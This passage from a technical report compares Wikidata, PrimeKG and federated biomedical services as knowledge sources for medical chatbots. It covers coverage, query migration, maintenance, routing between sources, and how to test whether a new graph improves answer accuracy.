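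More coverage need not mean better evidence, because a graph can contain both entities in a claim without containing the relation between them. If a model claims that migraine causes epilepsy, a graph with nodes for both conditions covers the claim even if no edge connects them. With BioPortal, MedRAGChecker also gives a score of 0.2 to 0.7 to two entities that share ancestors in a classification. Migraine and epilepsy are both brain disorders, so the claim could get some support from a fact unrelated to causation. A larger collection also has more similar names, so the software has more chances to choose the wrong one.

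Coverage also depends on whether researchers count individual entities or pairs of entities. DRKG contained 83% of the individual entities in one model's answers to PubMedQA questions, but only 49% of the pairs.

Selective gating, the rule that limits when a graph score can change a verdict, may explain most of the drop in measured hallucination rate (from 34.2% to 25.2%) that Ji and colleagues credit to BioPortal's wider coverage. Their detailed results give smaller figures. Averaged over the three models that wrote the answers, the rate was 19.9% with the text check alone, 21.1% with DRKG, 20.4% with BioPortal, and 15.0% with BioPortal and gating. They didn't report DRKG with gating. Coverage may still have helped a little, since the gap between DRKG and BioPortal was wider (24.9% and 21.2%) when GPT-4.1 did the text check.

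The software also linked entities and scored claims differently for DRKG and BioPortal, which makes the effect of coverage even harder to isolate. The team left out gating for DRKG because most of its scores fell below the threshold and would have triggered the rule. A developer who changes graphs therefore has to set such thresholds again.

### Sixty-one services at once

In federated retrieval, a system queries many sources and combines the results instead of choosing one graph. Joy and Su (2026) did this in *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, using BioThings Explorer, which connects to 61 biomedical services. Their software turned the returned triples into sentences and added them to the prompt.

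Three of the four question sets are based on DrugMechDB, a curated database of how drugs work. Genes have standard names, so answers to the gene questions had to match the reference exactly. For the other two sets, the table gives the share of answers with a semantic similarity of at least 0.90 to the reference.

| Question | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Which gene is related to this disease? | 33% → 77% | 56% → 80% |
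| Through which gene does this drug act? (798 questions) | 51.0% → 75.8% | 69.8% → 78.6% |
| Which biochemical does this drug affect? (201) | 13.9% → 25.4% | 14.9% → 26.4% |
| Which drug treats this disease through this process? (842) | 13.1% → 13.7% | 15.3% → 17.1% |

Retrieval helped greatly with questions about genes, but Joy and Su found no systematic gain on the 842 questions about drugs and biological processes. Of the four sets, this one is closest to the questions patients ask about treatment, although few patients would name a biological process.

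The study also reports how individual answers changed, which most studies in this field don't. On the 798 gene questions, retrieval corrected 245 of GPT-4o mini's answers and made 47 correct ones wrong. For GPT-4o, it corrected 119 and made 49 wrong. GPT-4o had answered about 557 questions correctly without retrieval, so retrieval made roughly one in 11 of those answers wrong, even though it raised overall accuracy by almost nine points.

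Joy and Su found two main reasons why retrieval made some of GPT-4o mini's answers worse. Either the right entity was in the prompt but buried among many less specific ones, or the services lacked the relevant relation. A few cases were near misses, such as chloramphenicol palmitate in place of chloramphenicol, the antibiotic it is made from.

The best amount of evidence also varied with the kind of question. For questions about biochemicals, the gain survived when the software discarded 90% of the retrieved facts. For questions about drugs and processes, the small gain nearly disappeared once it discarded more than 40%. A cut-off that works for one kind of question may therefore discard the facts needed to answer another.

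Joy and Su didn't test a single graph for comparison, so the study doesn't show that 61 services are better than one good graph. They also made retrieval easier by labelling the entities in advance and deciding what type of answer to fetch for each set. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 found all the required entities in 89% to 99% of the questions, but those questions followed fixed templates that patients don't use.

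Federation also makes a chatbot depend on more servers. If an answer needs ten services and each is independently available 99% of the time, all ten will be available only about 90% of the time. Joy and Su stored the services' replies so that others could repeat the tests, but a live chatbot might retrieve different facts from one day to the next.

### Moving one question from Wikidata to PrimeKG

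Suppose a developer wants to move the question "Which drugs treat tuberculosis?" from Wikidata to PrimeKG. In Wikidata, the query is short:

```
SELECT ?drug
WHERE { wd:Q12204 wdt:P2176 ?drug . }
```

If the developer has loaded PrimeKG into a Neo4j database, with edges running from drug to disease, the equivalent is:

```
MATCH (dr:drug)-[:indication]->(d:disease {name:"tuberculosis"})
RETURN dr.name;
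```

Almost every part of the query has changed:

| Part | Wikidata | PrimeKG |
|---|---|---|
| Disease identifier | Q12204 | A MONDO number |
| Drug identifier | Another Q number | A DrugBank number |
| Relation | P2176 | indication |
| Direction | Disease to drug | Depends on how the developer loads the file |
| Query language | SPARQL | Cypher, or another language the chosen database supports |
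| Entity linker in MultiHal | Falcon 2.0 | Needs a replacement or a translation step |

The developer could keep Falcon 2.0 and translate its results into MONDO or DrugBank identifiers, which many Wikidata items include. Any missing or wrong identifiers in Wikidata would carry over. PrimeKG's grouped diseases also have identifiers that join several MONDO numbers, so an exact search for one of those numbers finds nothing. A biomedical linker based on UMLS would probably work better, but the developer would have to test it on the words patients use.

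The relations don't match exactly either. P2176 covers drugs and other therapies, while PrimeKG covers only drugs and separates approved uses from off-label ones. The developer has to decide whether an off-label use counts as a treatment. Someone asking what doctors might prescribe may want both kinds of use, but the answer should mark which are approved.

If the developer loads both copies of each relationship in PrimeKG's file, a search works with its arrow pointing either way but returns more duplicate paths. With only one copy, as in Pusch and Conrad's system, the arrow's direction matters. The model that reads the facts can also get the direction wrong. Anuyah and colleagues classified 33 wrong answers to the shared-fact questions. Nine reversed cause and effect, and eight put a two-step chain in the wrong order.

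Finding useful paths would also be harder. Lavrinovics and colleagues search for any path of up to two hops between an entity in the question and one in the answer. PrimeKG has so many drug interactions that this search could find many paths like the following:

```
(drug A, interacts with, drug B)
(drug B, indication, tuberculosis)
```

Both triples may be true, but they don't show that drug A treats tuberculosis. The developer would need to exclude interaction edges for treatment questions or use a stricter filter than MultiHal's. MultiHal also has separate queries for answers that are dates or numbers, which would have no equivalent for PrimeKG because its edges contain neither.

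Replacing Wikidata with PrimeKG would make some questions about tuberculosis unanswerable, because PrimeKG has no node types for microbes, medical tests or specialties. But PrimeKG has far more information about contraindications, side effects and drug interactions, which could matter more to someone already taking isoniazid.

A developer who replaces the graph has to rewrite the linking, queries and filters but can keep the rest of MultiHal's program. A mistake in any of the rewritten parts may produce an empty list without an error message.

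### Running and maintaining the graph

Wikidata has a public endpoint, but PrimeKG comes as a file, so someone has to load it into a database, keep the server running and rebuild the graph when its sources change.

| | Wikidata | PrimeKG |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | CC0, which allows any use | Free to download, but some of its sources restrict commercial use |
| Languages | Many, with very uneven coverage | English names |
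| Freshness | Editors can change it at any time | Mostly 2021 data unless someone rebuilds it |
| Uptime | Depends on Wikimedia's public service | Depends on the developer's own server |
| Provenance | References for many statements, fewer for treatments | Source databases, but no paper attached to each edge |
| Non-medical facts | People, places, organisations and much else | Almost none |

A company should check the licence terms before it writes any code. SIDER and DrugBank, which supply PrimeKG's side effects and drug interactions, both restrict commercial use of at least some of their data. A company selling a chatbot might have to buy a licence or remove those edges, though a university project may have no difficulty.

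PrimeKG's English names would also make it harder to link MultiHal's questions, which are in six languages. The software could translate each question before linking it, or use Wikidata's names in other languages and then convert the identifiers. Either method adds a step that can introduce errors.

Wikidata's advantage in freshness is smaller than it looks in the table. An editor can add a new drug warning within minutes, but someone has to do it. PrimeKG has a known cutoff, so a developer can at least tell users that its data stops in 2021. Neither graph should be the only source for recent drug warnings.

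Running a private server lets the developer control when the data changes and keep patients' questions within the organisation. It also makes the developer responsible for every failure. A small clinic may reasonably prefer a public service with occasional interruptions to a server that nobody on its staff can repair.

### Wikidata's split query service

Developers who stay with Wikidata may also have to rewrite queries. On 9 May 2025, the query service split into a main graph, which kept diseases and drugs, and a second graph for scholarly articles, according to Wikidata's *SPARQL query service/WDQS graph split*. The old endpoint for the full graph had no formal reliability targets in its final months (Wikimedia Phabricator).

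A query about only diseases and drugs still works. A query for papers about tuberculosis now has to go to the scholarly endpoint, because the main one would return an empty list. The split can also make sources harder to display, because many medical statements cite a paper whose title is now in the other graph.

MultiHal's paths date from April 2025, just before the split, so comparing them with new PrimeKG paths would require allowing for that change.

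The split created a lot of work for Scholia, a website that uses Wikidata to profile researchers and subjects. Volunteers had to test each of its more than 350 queries separately, according to *The April 2025 Scholia hackathon* (2025). Scholia's developers also posted a notice telling visitors that this version of the site had access to only part of the data, and directed them to a mirror with the full content.

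More changes are likely because Wikimedia plans to replace Blazegraph, the database behind the query service. Wikidata's *Proposal* for a successor selects QLever. Engineers planned to test QLever and a rival, Virtuoso, by replaying real queries, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Hypothesis WE2.5.1*. Even Wikidata's tool for finding statements that break its data rules needs new queries, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update WikibaseQualityConstraint (WBQC) to use the new query service backend*.

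MultiHal could be affected too, because its path queries use a Wikidata service that converts identifiers into readable names. QLever had no direct equivalent when volunteers adapted Scholia to it, and their workaround made some queries slower and heavier.

Wikimedia's *Wikidata MCP*, a 2026 conference session, presents tools that let a language model search for entities by meaning and help it write queries. Even with the same graph, these tools could prevent some of the linking errors that affected MultiHal, but they can't supply a contraindication that Wikidata lacks.

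### Replacing, merging or routing

Replacing Wikidata altogether makes sense only for a system that answers a narrow range of questions. Of MultiHal's 7,095 questions, 191 come from its PubMed, COVID and health sets. If PrimeKG were the only graph, nearly all the other questions would lose their evidence. A health chatbot would lose less but would still need non-medical facts for some questions.

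Merging two graphs keeps the facts from both, but the developer has to work out which nodes refer to the same thing. If the software fails to match two nodes for one disease, a search may find the disease's treatments but miss its warnings. If it joins nodes for two different diseases, patients may get advice about the wrong one. Merging can also make evidence look stronger than it is, because the same triple in two graphs may come from a single source. Each triple should therefore keep a label naming its source.

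Anuyah and colleagues found that adding a second relevant graph usually lowered accuracy, which is another reason for caution about merging graphs. A good ranking step might remove the distracting facts, but they didn't test one.

Routing means choosing a source for each question. Software could send a question about drug interactions to PrimeKG, one about a local clinic to Wikidata, and one about a trial's findings to a search of medical papers. It should also be able to use no graph, because five of the seven models did best without one on the joint-graph questions.

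I think routing is the most promising option for a general health chatbot, but there is little evidence for it. Anuyah and colleagues leave it to future work. Joy and Su themselves chose the type of search for each question set, so their results show that targeted retrieval can work, but not that software can reliably choose the target. Some questions also need more than one source. A traveller with tuberculosis might ask whether isoniazid is safe with another medicine and where to get more of it abroad. A router that chose only one graph would leave half of that question unanswered.

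### A test before the swap

A developer can test whether a new graph helps by running the same model with no graph, the old graph and the new one. The questions should come from the people who will use the system, because questions written from one of the graphs would favour that graph. A pharmacist or doctor should prepare the correct answers from current medical sources.

The linking rate is the share of medical terms that the linker, the software that connects terms to the graph, matches to a node. Wrong matches count towards this rate, so someone needs to check a sample by hand. If a linker matches 95% of terms and 76% of its matches are correct, it gets 72% of all terms right. A linker that matches 80% of terms and is correct 95% of the time gets 76% right.

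Coverage should be measured as the share of questions for which the graph contains the relation needed to answer them, including any important conditions. A question about whether a drug is safe in pregnancy isn't covered just because the graph has nodes for the drug and for pregnancy.

A comparison with no graph is essential for measuring accuracy. On the joint-graph questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66% with the Alzheimer's graph and 67% with the joint one. A developer who compared only those two scores would see a small improvement and miss that the model scored 83% with no graph.

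The developer should then count the answers that changed. If b is the number the new graph corrected and c the number it spoiled, McNemar's test gives:

```
(b − c)² / (b + c)
```

If the graph made no real difference, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. Joy and Su's figures for GPT-4o, 119 answers corrected and 49 spoiled, give about 29, so the gain is very unlikely to be chance. With 12 corrected and 8 spoiled, the value is only 0.8, and the developer would need more questions to tell whether the graph helped.

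The test weights every error equally, but getting a gene's name wrong matters much less than telling a patient that a dangerous drug combination is safe. A clinician should therefore read every answer that changed and count the harmful changes separately. Even if there are none in 300 questions, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, which would be too high for a service that answers thousands of questions about medicines every day.
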